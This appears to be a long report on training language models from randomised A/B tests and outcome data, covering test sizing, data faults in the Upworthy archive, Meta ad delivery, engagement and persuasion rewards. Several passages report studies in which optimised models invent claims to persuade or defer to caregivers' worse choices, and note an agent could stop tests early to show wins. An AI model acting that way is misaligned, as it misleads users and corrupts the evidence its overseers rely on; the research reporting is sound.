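Bandit algorithms can reduce these losses. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) reports a simulation in which one such algorithm gained 3.7% more clicks overall than running an ordinary test and then showing the winning headline.

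### Tests that maximise profit

Companies often test two versions on part of their audience and then show the winner to everyone else. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, calculate how large the test should be to earn the most over both stages. A longer test shows the worse version to more people, but a shorter one increases the risk of choosing it for everyone else. If the company has no reason beforehand to favour either version, the best number of people per version is

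$$n^*=\frac{\sqrt{9k^2+4kN}-3k}{4},\qquad k=\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of people the company can reach, $s$ is the standard deviation of individual responses ($\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for clicks), and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the versions' true average responses, which the company can estimate from earlier tests.

Feit and Berman apply the formula to a web page with 100,000 expected visitors and an average click rate of 68%. They estimate from 2,101 earlier website tests that the true click rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The most profitable test shows each version to 2,284 visitors. A standard test designed to detect a 2% relative improvement would need 18,468 per version.

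| | Most profitable test | Standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors per version | 2,284 | 18,468 |
| Probability of choosing the worse page | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Expected clicks from all 100,000 visitors | 69,536 | 69,060 |

The smaller test leads to more mistakes but also more clicks. Most of these mistakes are between two pages that are almost equally good, so choosing the worse one loses few clicks. The standard test shows the worse page to thousands more people in order to avoid these mistakes.

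A developer who wants training data may care more about wrong labels. If the data record only which page won, a wrong label for two nearly equal pages carries as much weight in training as a correct label for two very different ones. In this example, the company would give up 476 clicks to lower the probability of a wrong label by 6.4 percentage points, or about 7,400 clicks per wrong label avoided. Training on the click counts is a remedy that sacrifices fewer clicks, because the counts show that the result was close.

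For two groups of equal size, Feit and Berman's formula for the probability of choosing the worse version simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The next table applies both formulas to two headlines with an average CTR of 1.5%. It assumes that $\sigma$ is 20% of that CTR.

| Total impressions available for the article | Most profitable test, impressions per headline | Wrong labels |
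|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,300 | 16% |
| 1 million | 19,000 | 9% |
| 10 million | 63,000 | 5% |

Feit and Berman warn that their formula makes tests somewhat too small when fewer than 5% of people respond, so these sizes are approximate. Still, Upworthy's 3,569 impressions per headline look reasonable for a publisher that wants clicks. The table also shows why large companies get better training data from their ordinary tests. Longer tests are worthwhile when more people will go on to see the winner, so the tests these companies would run anyway produce more reliable labels.

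The recommended size depends heavily on how much the company expects the versions to differ. In another example, Feit and Berman consider whether an advertiser should show an advertisement to a million people. Sales average about $10 per person, with a standard deviation of $104. A standard test would need 4.78 million people per group, more than the advertiser could reach, while the most profitable test needs 11,391 and leads to the wrong choice only 6.9% of the time. Much of this gap arises because the standard test is sized to detect a difference of 19 cents per person, while the smaller test is sized for a typical difference of several dollars. If the true difference were 19 cents, the smaller test would pick the better option only slightly more than half the time.

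### Who has enough traffic

AdLlama's training data included about 5.5 million advertisement texts, each with at least 2,000 impressions, for a total of at least 11 billion. That is about 20 times as many impressions as in the Upworthy archive. At its average traffic, Upworthy would have needed more than ten years to collect that many, even if it had used every impression for testing.

Only a few very large advertising, shopping and social media platforms can supply data on this scale. Meta's data were cheap because advertisers were already paying to show the texts, but the data were not randomised.

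A smaller company may need far less traffic than Meta did. Jung and An's model learned to rank Upworthy's headlines well from about 110 million impressions, all from one site with a recognisable style, whereas Meta needed a model that could write for businesses as different as restaurants and software companies. A publisher of Upworthy's size could collect enough data in a year or two to train a model for its own headlines, but a small newsletter could not.

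Labels from annotators use no traffic. Jiang and colleagues argue that a CTR based on thousands of impressions is less noisy than the opinions of a handful of annotators. This is probably true if the aim is to predict clicks, which people are bad at guessing. But a few careful readers can often tell whether an answer is correct, and if people clicked on right and wrong answers equally often, no number of impressions would reveal the difference.

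## What does it take to run experiments that can feed training?

A company with enough traffic still needs software and staff to set up each test, run it and turn the result into a label that a model can learn from. Large companies already have much of this because they test their products all the time. Kohavi and colleagues report that Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. But a test that is good enough for choosing a headline can still be a poor source of training data, because a developer may need the exact texts, the counts and evidence of random assignment years after the editor has picked the winner.

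A publisher that wants to train a headline model on its own tests writes several headlines for each article, reviews them, randomly assigns each visitor one of them, records what each visitor saw and waits for clicks. It then checks the data, retrains the model, tests the new version against the old one and repeats the process.

### Writing and reviewing the variants

A language model can write hundreds of headlines in minutes, but someone has to check that each one is true and fits the article before visitors see it, so review soon takes longer than writing. Upworthy's staff held back many of their own ideas. According to Matias and colleagues, the site's system contained 78,232 combinations of headline and picture that never went into a proper test, about one for every two that did. Some were drafts that writers never submitted, and others were proposals that editors turned down.

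Drafts that reviewers reject produce no click data, so a model trained only on clicks could keep writing similar ones. It therefore makes sense to store these drafts with the reasons for rejection and train against them separately.

Editors have to finish reviewing the headlines before the test starts. If an editor removes a false headline halfway through, the others keep collecting clicks from later visitors, so comparing the totals mixes the effect of the headline with the effect of the time of day.

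### Assigning visitors and recording what they saw

The assignment software has to choose at random but give the same person the same variant on every visit. A common method combines the person's ID with the test's ID and converts the result into a number that looks random but never changes for that person and test. An even number might mean the first headline and an odd number the second. But people who delete their cookies or switch from a phone to a laptop get a new ID and may see both. Upworthy assigned browser sessions, so a returning reader could count as a new participant. That does little harm in a short headline test, but it would ruin a test of whether readers come back the next month.

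The analysis has to use the same unit that the software assigned, such as users. Kohavi and colleagues point out that the small study of rounded buttons assigned users but analysed visits. Repeat visits by one user are not independent, so analysing them as if they were can make a result look more certain than it is.

For each impression, the system should log the exact text, the variant, the time and the position on the page. For machine-written text, it should also log the model's version and instructions. Small changes to stored text are easy to miss. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026), which tested whether language models can rank Upworthy's headlines, used a copy of the data without the headlines' line breaks and later traced one altered headline to this. A missing line break is harmless, but if the system cut off the end of a headline, a developer would train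 on text that no visitor saw.

Some columns in Upworthy's records are unreliable as training data. The "significance" column contains the results of a formula that engineers kept changing, so its values can't be compared across the archive. The "winner" column marks the version that editors chose to publish, which was sometimes not the one with the most clicks, so a model trained on it would partly learn the editors' taste. The counts of clicks and impressions remain usable because they mean the same thing in every row.

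### Unequal groups

Once the clicks are in, the first check is whether the groups have the sizes they should have. Practitioners call a large deviation a sample ratio mismatch. If two variants should get equal traffic and receive $n_1$ and $n_2$ impressions, the difference in standard errors is

$$z=\frac{n_1-n_2}{\sqrt{n_1+n_2}}$$

Upworthy's cartoon and older-brother headlines had 4,155 and 4,080 impressions, so $z$ is 0.8, which is unremarkable. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Google Ads comparison in which curved advertisements received 65,495 impressions and sharp-angled ones 83,331. Here $z$ is 46, and chance would practically never produce such a gap. A company that runs thousands of tests needs a strict threshold, because a threshold of two standard errors would raise a false alarm in one sound test out of twenty.

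The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, tested a donation box with rounded corners and measured an effect of −15%. Its staff found this implausible and asked an outside statistician, who noticed that the groups were unequal. A bug had caused the rounded-corner group's share of the data to drift between 50% and 100% during the test.

*Taxonomy Of Causes*, a guide for people who run such tests, lists faulty random functions, corrupted user IDs and carry-over from earlier tests among the causes of mismatched group sizes. Carry-over can occur when a bad variant drives people away and the company reuses the same groups, so the next test starts with one group smaller than the other. The people who left probably differ from those who stayed, so adjusting the totals doesn't make the groups comparable. It is safest to leave such a test out of the training data.

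Equal groups don't prove that the assignment was random, since two groups of the same size can still contain different kinds of people.

### Stopping early

Ending a test as soon as the result looks good, as Upworthy's editors could, produces false winners. If an editor compares two equally good headlines at five evenly spaced moments and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the editor will declare a winner 14% of the time. With twenty checks, this rises to about 25%.

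The simplest remedy is to fix the length of the test beforehand. Kohavi and colleagues set their button test at the theme park SeaWorld Orlando to run for six weeks and stopped it on schedule. A news site can't always wait, but it can require a much larger lead to stop a test at the early checks than at the last one.

Training on the counts instead of the winners limits the damage, because a test that ended early has few impressions and therefore little influence.

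### Visitors and tests that affect one another

An A/B test can mislead if the variant one person sees changes what other people do. This can happen when people share what they read, or when the variants compete for the same audience. In the test of AdLlama, Meta randomly assigned advertisers, but their advertisements appeared to the same pool of Facebook users. Someone who clicks on one advertisement may have less time for the next. As a hypothetical example, if AdLlama raised its own advertisers' clicks by 3% and lowered the others' by 3%, the test would show a gain of about 6%, even though giving the model to everyone would gain nothing. Jiang and colleagues saw no change in the number of impressions per advertiser, so AdLlama's advertisers don't seem to have taken impressions from the others, though they may have taken clicks.

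Companies can reduce such interference by assigning whole cities or markets instead of individuals, but fifty cities provide far less evidence than five million users assigned separately.

Tests can also interfere with one another. Upworthy avoided this by running one test at a time on the whole site, but Microsoft averages more than 270 new tests a day, so many must overlap. Overlap is harmless if the company assigns people to each test independently. For example, if a headline test overlaps with a test of a new page layout, half the visitors who see each headline also see the new layout, which raises or lowers both click rates alike. If a fault linked the two assignments, one headline would appear with the new layout more often, which would skew the comparison.

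Even when each test assigns visitors independently, a long headline may win on the old layout and lose on the new one. The headline test then measures the average effect over both layouts, and the label may be wrong once the company adopts one of them. The log should therefore include the other tests each visitor was in.

### The fault in the Upworthy archive

The Upworthy archive failed the check on group sizes. Matias, Munger and colleagues report in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (2024) that 7,004 of the 32,487 tests, all those from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, may not have been properly randomised. The maintainers are certain that some of these tests had unequal groups, but they can't say exactly which ones the fault affected. They advise researchers studying cause and effect to leave out the whole period.

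Matias recounts that before they published the archive, they had looked for such problems by interviewing engineers, reading the code that assigned the variants and running simulations. The code was sound. The problem probably came from the cache, which was run by another company, Cloudflare, and served one variant at a time. No engineer remembers the fault, so this is still a hypothesis, but it fits the way the imbalance varied with the hour at which Upworthy published the test.

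A model trained on data from these months learns from differences between hours as well as between headlines. How much this matters depends on how strongly click rates varied over time. Suppose each headline appeared in five separate stretches and the audience's click rate typically varied by 30% from one stretch to another. At Upworthy's usual traffic, two equally good headlines would then show a statistically significant difference about 16% of the time instead of 5%. A developer who keeps only significant pairs would keep these false positives too. Still, the errors should be mostly random, because the caching should have been unrelated to headline style, so many of them should cancel out.

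The maintainers contacted seven research teams that had published causal findings from the archive. The teams repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and no finding changed materially, including one that negative words raise click rates. This suggests that the doubtful tests did not distort findings about the average effects of words, which most of the archive's sound tests also support. It is weaker evidence about language models, which can pick up rarer patterns from fewer examples.

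Jung and An excluded the period, and so did *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026). Ye and colleagues describe removing only the tests that compared pictures, as does Loghmani, so their models were probably trained on some faulty tests and probably evaluated on some too.

Filtering by date is safer than relying on the column that marks the affected tests. That column is called "problem" in the correction but "randomization_imbalace_risk" [sic] in the Upworthy Research Archive's documentation. The copy of the archive used in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* had no column with either name.

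### When a platform chooses who sees each version

Many smaller companies have no assignment software and use an advertising platform's testing tools instead. In Meta's A/B tests, the platform randomly divides users into groups and makes each group eligible for one version of an advertisement. Not all eligible users see it, because Meta holds an auction each time a user could see an advertisement, and the result depends partly on a prediction of how that user will respond to that advertisement. One version may therefore go mostly to young men and the other mostly to older women, which researchers call divergent delivery.

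An advertising system that shows two equally good texts to different mixes of users can make one look better. Suppose some users click on 4% of advertisements and others on 1%, whatever the wording. If 60% of the first text's audience are frequent clickers, its click-through rate (CTR) will be 2.8%. If only 40% of the second text's audience are frequent clickers, its CTR will be 2.2%. The first text will appear 27% better, and more traffic won't correct the error.

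In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Meta, measured how common this is. They compared the audiences for each version in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, such as age, sex and the numbers Meta uses to describe a user's interests. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. The figure was only 0.16% for Meta's Lift tests, which compare people who can be shown a campaign with people who can't. In a Lift test, the system selects users in the same way for both groups, then withholds the ad from one group.

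Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance when the versions had identical goals, target audiences, budgets, bids and placements. But only three of the 181,890 tests met all these conditions, and a search over two years found 17 more. Twenty tests is a small sample to base a general rule on, and the researchers don't guarantee that matching these settings prevents imbalance.

They also argue that divergent delivery is deliberate and useful. An advertiser wants to know how each version will perform when Meta's system delivers it, and the test measures that. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024) stresses instead that advertisers can't detect how the audiences differ, so they can't tell what to conclude about the text from the result. How useful the data is for training depends on where the model's text will appear. A model that writes Facebook advertisements can benefit from learning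 which texts Meta's system delivers well, but that lesson may be wrong for an email that goes to everyone on a list.

The preference pairs for AdLlama came from a different tool, Multiple Text Optimization, which Burtch and colleagues did not study. It is therefore an inference that divergent delivery affected those pairs, but a strong one, because the tool appears to choose a wording for each user without first dividing users into random groups. The requirement of 2,000 impressions would add a second distortion, because a wording dropped early would never reach that number, so the reward model's training data would contain few of the clearest failures. The later randomised test still found a gain, so the pairs must also have contained useful information about the texts.

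### Retraining, and how long a cycle takes

Once the publisher has clean data, it retrains its model and tests the new version against the old one. This test can also supply the next round of training data if both models write headlines for the same articles. The AdLlama test could not supply such data directly, because each advertiser had only one of the two models and different advertisers promoted different products.

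The live tests take most of the time. Alibaba tested product titles for two weeks to collect training pairs and for another two weeks to compare the finished models. If review and retraining took two more weeks, a company could complete about eight cycles a year. With a ten-week test like Meta's, it could complete only three or four.

Live A/B tests are far too slow for reinforcement learning to use their results directly. Baidu's RELATE experiment ran for 150 training steps, which would have taken almost six years with a two-week test for each step. *A/B Agent*, a 2026 paper from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, avoids conventional reinforcement learning because feedback from its tests is sparse and late. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a reward model, which learns from finished tests.

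Tests of an old model's titles become less useful for training as the model changes. If the old model often wrote titles that were too long, many pairs will have trained it to write shorter ones. Once it does, training on those pairs adds little. The new model may have developed a different fault, such as putting "limited offer" in every title, and no old pair will correct it because the old model never wrote that way.

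What attracts readers also changes. Other publishers copied Upworthy's style, and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show fewer posts in that style. A model trained on the archive learns what attracted people before they had seen thousands of imitations.

*TEA-Time* offers a way to update old results by repeating a few of them. Suppose that headline A beat B by 0.6 percentage points in January, and that C beat D by 0.4 points in January but only 0.2 in July. The estimate for A and B in July is then

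$$\Delta_{AB}^{\text{July}}=\Delta_{AB}^{\text{Jan}}\times\frac{\Delta_{CD}^{\text{July}}}{\Delta_{CD}^{\text{Jan}}}=0.6\times\frac{0.2}{0.4}=0.3$$

In this simple form, the method assumes that all differences grow or shrink by the same factor over time, so it would miss a change such as readers tiring of the word "shocking" while still liking numbers. But a company that repeats some old tests will at least notice when many of the winners have changed.

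### Handing the work to agents

According to *A/B Agent*, an experienced engineer often needs several hours to analyse one test and decide what to try next. At three hours each, Upworthy's 39 tests a day would have occupied about 15 people full time. Kuaishou's system gives this work to language models. It stores past experiments by business area and goal, looks up relevant ones for each new request, and proposes a change. Five model-based judges rate the proposal for qualities such as correctness and feasibility. After a live test, the system adds up the gains in the main metrics, subtracts a penalty for any guardrail metric that got worse, and chooses the settings for the next test.

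In a live deployment, the system raised the value of goods sold by 4.8% and improved every guardrail metric. This gain is unusually large by Kohavi and colleagues' standards. A system that runs many rounds and keeps the best result will sometimes keep one that looks good by chance, so the final version needs a new test.

*A/B Agent* adjusts how Kuaishou recommends products and doesn't write texts or retrain a language model, but the steps it automates are much the same. An agent could also check group sizes or compare logs with what the site displayed. People should still fix the length of each test and the rules for discarding data beforehand, because an agent that aims for wins could otherwise stop a test when random variation happens to show one. Some faults will remain hard to find from the data alone. The maintainers of the Upworthy archive arrived at the cache theory by talking to former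 Upworthy staff.

### Consent and harm

*How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) observes that website visitors usually don't know they are in an experiment. In the United States, academic researchers must follow the Common Rule, regulations for research on people that include review by an ethics committee. Matias and colleagues note that headline writers need no such review. Whether an experiment must be reviewed therefore depends on who runs it, even if the risk to the reader is the same.

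The case for testing headlines without special consent is that the company could publish either version anyway without asking readers. Showing the two versions at random exposes readers to nothing worse than showing one of them to everybody. A test may even protect readers, because the company finds out sooner which version is bad. Asking for consent would also spoil many tests, since people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

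This argument works only for texts that the company would have been willing to publish without a test. It is much weaker for machine-written variants that nobody has read, or for odd variants that a developer includes only because the model needs varied examples. If the results are also used for training, a reader's click helps choose today's headline and helps train a model to influence other people later. A reader might reasonably object to the second use while accepting ordinary product tests.

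A worse message can do more harm when it concerns health. Loghmani mentions using this kind of training for messages that encourage patients to take their medication, and Jiang and colleagues suggest vaccination campaigns. Suppose a pharmacy sends two different reminders to 10,000 patients each, and the share who take their medicine is one percentage point lower with the worse one. About 100 people then miss medicine they would have taken with the better reminder. If the better reminder was already the pharmacy's standard one, those people missed their medicine because of the test. If the pharmacy would otherwise have sent the worse reminder to all 20,000, about 100 more people took their medicine because of the test.

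A pharmacy testing reminders should always include its standard one, have a clinician approve every alternative, and ask patients for consent where a worse message could injure them. It should also write a rule in advance for stopping the test if patients in one group do badly. It should stop a test that is hurting people even though stopping early can exaggerate the difference between groups and make the result less useful for training.

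Outsiders can rarely check how companies handle any of this. Matias wrote in 2024 that European regulators were debating whether companies might have to release their archives of A/B tests, and that a Minnesota law due to take effect in 2025 would require technology firms to do so. Publication would let other people look for harm and faulty data, though it would not give participants a choice.

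## Which outcomes and situations can an experiment cover?

A sound A/B test shows how the people who took part responded to the texts they saw, on the outcome the company recorded, while the test ran. A model trained on the result has to write new texts for other people at a later date, and its developer often cares about something the company never recorded. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the result will hold under any of these changes.

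### New texts, other readers and later years

Random assignment makes the groups of readers comparable, but it doesn't change which features occur together in the texts. According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), a reward model can score an untested text correctly only if people's reactions depend on a limited set of features, such as tone, length and correctness, and the training texts contain these features in every combination. Real texts often lack some combinations. For example, complete answers are rarely short. If people prefer the complete answers in a test, the model can't learn whether they liked the completeness or the length, and showing the same answers to more people won't help. The developer has to write and test some answers that are both complete and short.

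The effect of a feature can also depend on the task. Summaries should usually be more concise than creative writing, so a model that learned about length from tests of summaries may write stories that are too short.

In another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask an assistant specialised questions and like answers full of jargon. A company could choose at random between a technical and a plain answer to each question, and the comparison would be fair for the experts who asked. But the company would have no evidence about how patients would react to the technical answer.

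Effects can vary widely even among the participants in one experiment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly assigned people to discuss a political issue with an AI or with a human persuader. The AI changed opinions more, by 8.7 percentage points among people who started with fairly low agreement and by 3.7 points among those who started with fairly high agreement, perhaps partly because the second group's agreement had less room to increase. Testing the AI only on the first group would overstate its advantage among other people.

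Audiences also change over time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of a chatbot on Chai, an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The paper compared versions only within the same test, because the app's users varied with the time of year. A reward model trained on several years of results has to combine tests from different times and predict how people who haven't joined yet will react.

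### Rare and late outcomes

Meta trained AdLlama on clicks because purchases were too rare, and an assistant's worst effects are much rarer than purchases. If one conversation in 100,000 led to a serious injury, a company would need at least 1.6 million conversations with each version to detect a doubling of that rate. It would also have to find out about the injuries, which happen after the user has closed the app.

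Other effects take months to appear. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a programming tutor in ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, and a random half also had an algorithm that chose practice problems to suit their progress. After five months, this half scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on an exam taken without AI.

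The analysis covered 770 students. By the rule of thumb from the section on traffic, a trial would need about 1,400 students to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, unless it used other information about them to reduce the noise. This trial produced only one comparison, between two ways of ordering exercises, while Alibaba's two-week test of product titles produced 500,000 preference pairs.

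Developers can train on an outcome they can measure sooner, but that outcome may favour the wrong version. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutoring with language models. One tutor engaged students more than reading did, but had no significant short-term advantage in learning. Other research in the review found that immediate success and lasting learning don't always go together. Only 10 of the 88 studies measured what people learned, and only one met the review's standard for showing that learners remembered it later or could apply it to new material.

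### What averages and logs leave out

Suppose a new version of an assistant makes 90% of users one percentage point more likely to solve their problem, and makes the other 10%, who write in a second language, five points less likely. The average rises by 0.4 points, so the new version wins. The company can discover the harm only if it knows which users are in the smaller group and analyses their results separately, which leaves it with a tenth of the data. A model trained on the overall winner will learn to write in the way that harms these users.

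The choice of what to test can also disadvantage a minority. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta chooses which versions of an assistant to test on users. Each test takes seven days and there are too few slots to test every version, so a model trained on logs first predicts how much each version will increase use of the assistant. A change that greatly helps a small group may barely affect average use and so never be tested.

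Some of the most important qualities of an answer, such as whether it is true, may not show up in the logs. Meta's logs record whether a user comes back within six hours, but Li and colleagues point out that people may come back either because the assistant helped them or because it didn't.

The person who reacts to an answer may not be the person it affects. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested models that advised caregivers about someone else's health. When the caregiver preferred a worse option, every model recommended inappropriate care more often in its next reply, even with the earlier conversation held constant. A company that trained a model on these caregivers' ratings could reward it for agreeing with them, without any rating from the patient.

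### Why headlines suit the method better than conversations

Thousands of people can see the same headline in the same place, and each person's decision to click can be attributed to that one short text. A conversation is harder to test because it differs from person to person and its outcome can't be attributed to a single message.

Few conversations share a context. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that in ordinary preference data, often no more than one user has scored a given answer to a given prompt. Two people who ask the same question and get the same answer will probably write different things next. Even if users always responded in the same way and a chatbot had only two possible replies at each of ten turns, there would be 1,024 different conversations.

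Credit for the outcome also has to be divided among many replies, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. If a student solves a problem after ten replies from a tutor, the success may be due to the third reply, to all of them together or to none. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about persuasion in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, where a reward at the end doesn't show which moves worked.

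Testing only the first reply avoids the difficulty but can miss differences that appear later in a conversation. In the study of caregivers, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 gave appropriate care in similar shares of first replies, 88.7% and 88.0%. By the fifth turn, Claude had maintained it in 80.7% of those cases and Kimi in 72.5%.

A company can still run a sound experiment on one turn in the middle of a conversation. It randomly chooses between two replies at that point, lets the conversation continue and measures the outcome at the end. The difference in average outcomes is the causal effect of the reply, including its influence on everything that follows. But one reply usually has a small effect. Suppose it moves a person's final opinion by one point on a scale of 0 to 100, and the changes in people's opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points. For each reply, the test would then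 need 6,400 conversations that had reached the same point.

In practice, the company would have to pool different conversations and compare kinds of reply, such as asking a question or giving an explanation. It could also randomly assign whole models to users. That would show which model does better, but not which of its replies made the difference.

Many developers instead score each reply separately. Adak and colleagues say these scores are easier to learn from than outcomes at the end, which are noisier. They also say the scores are further from the real goal and easier for a model to exploit.

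### Training on whether people stay

Chai divided credit among replies with a very simple rule. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a certain number of messages after it. If that number is one, the last reply in each conversation counts as a failure, even if the user left to have dinner, and every earlier reply counts as engaging, however dull. The rule was still useful with millions of examples.

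Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on such labels from ordinary use of the app, without random assignment. They also trained one of the models on use of a button that lets people ask for a different reply. At each turn, the app used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of four possible replies (best-of-N sampling). The researchers then ran a randomised test for 30 days, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

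| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures in the last column have margins of error of about 4.5 points. A team that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the version that did least for retention. Retention is slow to measure because the company has to keep each group on the same version for the whole month. Retention matters more to an entertainment app than to a general assistant, whose users may stay longer because the assistant hasn't solved their problem.

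*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes training on what users write after a reply, such as a correction. Unlike a user leaving, a correction shows what was wrong with the reply. But users choose whether to write one, and the method doesn't randomly assign the replies they respond to.

### Training on changed opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used changes in political opinion to select a model's replies. Almost 77,000 British adults took part in three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model and rated it again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

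Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. In new conversations, they used it for best-of-N sampling, choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With two open models, this increased the average effect by 2.3 percentage points, about a third of the 7.3 points measured without it. With more advanced commercial models, the gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Fine-tuning the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain.

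The selected replies were also less accurate. With the open models, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points, whereas imitation had raised it by 4.9. The reward model gave higher scores to replies with more factual claims, and some of the extra claims were wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Removing false claims might therefore reduce persuasion only a little, unlike removing exaggeration from a headline, but the researchers did not test this.

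The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, so the 2.3 points are a causal effect of selecting replies this way. The training data give weaker evidence about the effects of individual replies, because the researchers did not randomly choose between replies at the same point in a conversation. An undecided person may ask more questions, receive more facts and then change their mind. The reward model could attribute that change to the facts even if it would have happened anyway.

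The reward model also learned only from opinions that people gave right after the conversation. When the researchers contacted participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. A reward model trained on these later answers might prefer different replies, but collecting enough of them would require many participants to come back.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows, with simulated listeners, that reinforcement learning can go further than this kind of selection. Models were rewarded only for how far they moved the listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, training raised one model's average shift from 0.37 to 0.86, but its invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. People might notice more of these claims than the simulated listener did, so the experiment is weaker evidence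 about persuading humans.

### Health and learning

Hospitals can't randomly assign treatments just to collect training data, even for an outcome as important as survival. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses records of doctors' decisions instead. A language model proposes treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a second model helps choose among them. The second model's reward is zero until the end of the record, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Doctors may give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so a good treatment can appear to cause deaths. The single reward also covers a whole series of decisions, so it doesn't by itself show which ones affected survival.

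Companies can randomise messages about exercise much more easily. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) compared several systems with 54 participants and included a randomised comparison arm. Messages personalised by a language model received average ratings of about 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the others. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later field study, chose the technique for each health message with a bandit algorithm, which usually assigns messages partly at random. Users found these messages no more helpful than those from a language model alone. Both results concern what people thought of the messages, not whether their health or habits improved.

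Researchers have mostly trained tutoring models on predictions of student learning. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) applies DPO to pairs of tutor replies, which it ranks by two criteria. One is whether a model of the student predicts that the student's next answer will be correct. No real students took part, so there was no random assignment. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a simulator on real learners' data, then rewards a tutor when the simulated student's answer improves.

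In the Taipei trial, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned real students and measured what they had learned, but used the exam results only to evaluate the system. They had set up their algorithm with data from an earlier pilot study, and the algorithm chose the exercises without changing how the chatbot wrote. Training the chatbot's replies on exam results would have required many such trials.

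### Deciding which effects are wanted

An experiment can show that a reply makes people change their minds, come back or spend money, but someone still has to decide whether that effect is good. A chatbot skilled at changing beliefs could persuade people to abandon a conspiracy theory or to adopt one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The charity would count this as a success, but a donor who gave more than they could afford might disagree.

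The best argument for training on outcomes is that people often don't know what will help them. A student may prefer the tutor that gives away the answer, and only a later exam without help will show that the student learned less. An annotator who reads the conversation may make the same mistake. Stated opinions can also contain little information. On Chai, 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars, and reward models trained on ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%, while the best reward model trained on behaviour lengthened them by about 50%. The comparison is biased towards behaviour, because the better model had learned to predict almost exactly conversation length, and Chai requested ratings for only 5% of replies.

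The main argument against training on outcomes is that it rewards a result however the model achieved it. An invented fact that changes someone's mind gets the same reward as a true one. An annotator who recognises the invention can reject it even if it would have worked. Annotators can also consider people who are not in the experiment. If an assistant helps a user write a convincing scam, the user may be pleased and return the next day, but the company's data will not include the victim.

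Companies also tend to record what they earn money from, so "outcome data" often means clicks and visits. People's behaviour doesn't always show what they would choose on reflection. For example, they may stay up later on their phones than they would like. A company could ask people a month later whether they were glad they followed the advice, but their answers would again be stated opinions.

It therefore makes sense to use experiments and judgments for different questions. A trial can show which explanation helps students solve new problems a month later, and teachers can decide whether the explanation is honest and suitable for children. This works best where people agree on the goal and can measure it. Most of the evidence so far comes from headlines, emails and advertisements, where the company knows what it wants to measure. A general assistant also answers questions about illness,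 law and grief, so its developer would need a different outcome for each use, and some uses may have no outcome worth measuring.

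## Can historical records replace randomised tests?

Companies have usually published far more texts than they have tested. A holiday lettings site, for example, may have years of records showing each property's title, price and bookings, and training on them uses no extra traffic. But in Loghmani's example, the word "affordable" may look effective only because cheap properties attract more bookings, and a model trained on these records may then use it for a luxury riverside property.

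An invented example shows how such records can mislead. Suppose that properties with the word in their titles cost €60 a night on average and are booked on 60% of nights, while the others cost €110 and are booked on 48%. The word appears to raise bookings by 12 percentage points. But if each extra euro lowers bookings by 0.2 points, the €50 difference in price accounts for 10 of those points, and the word adds only 2.

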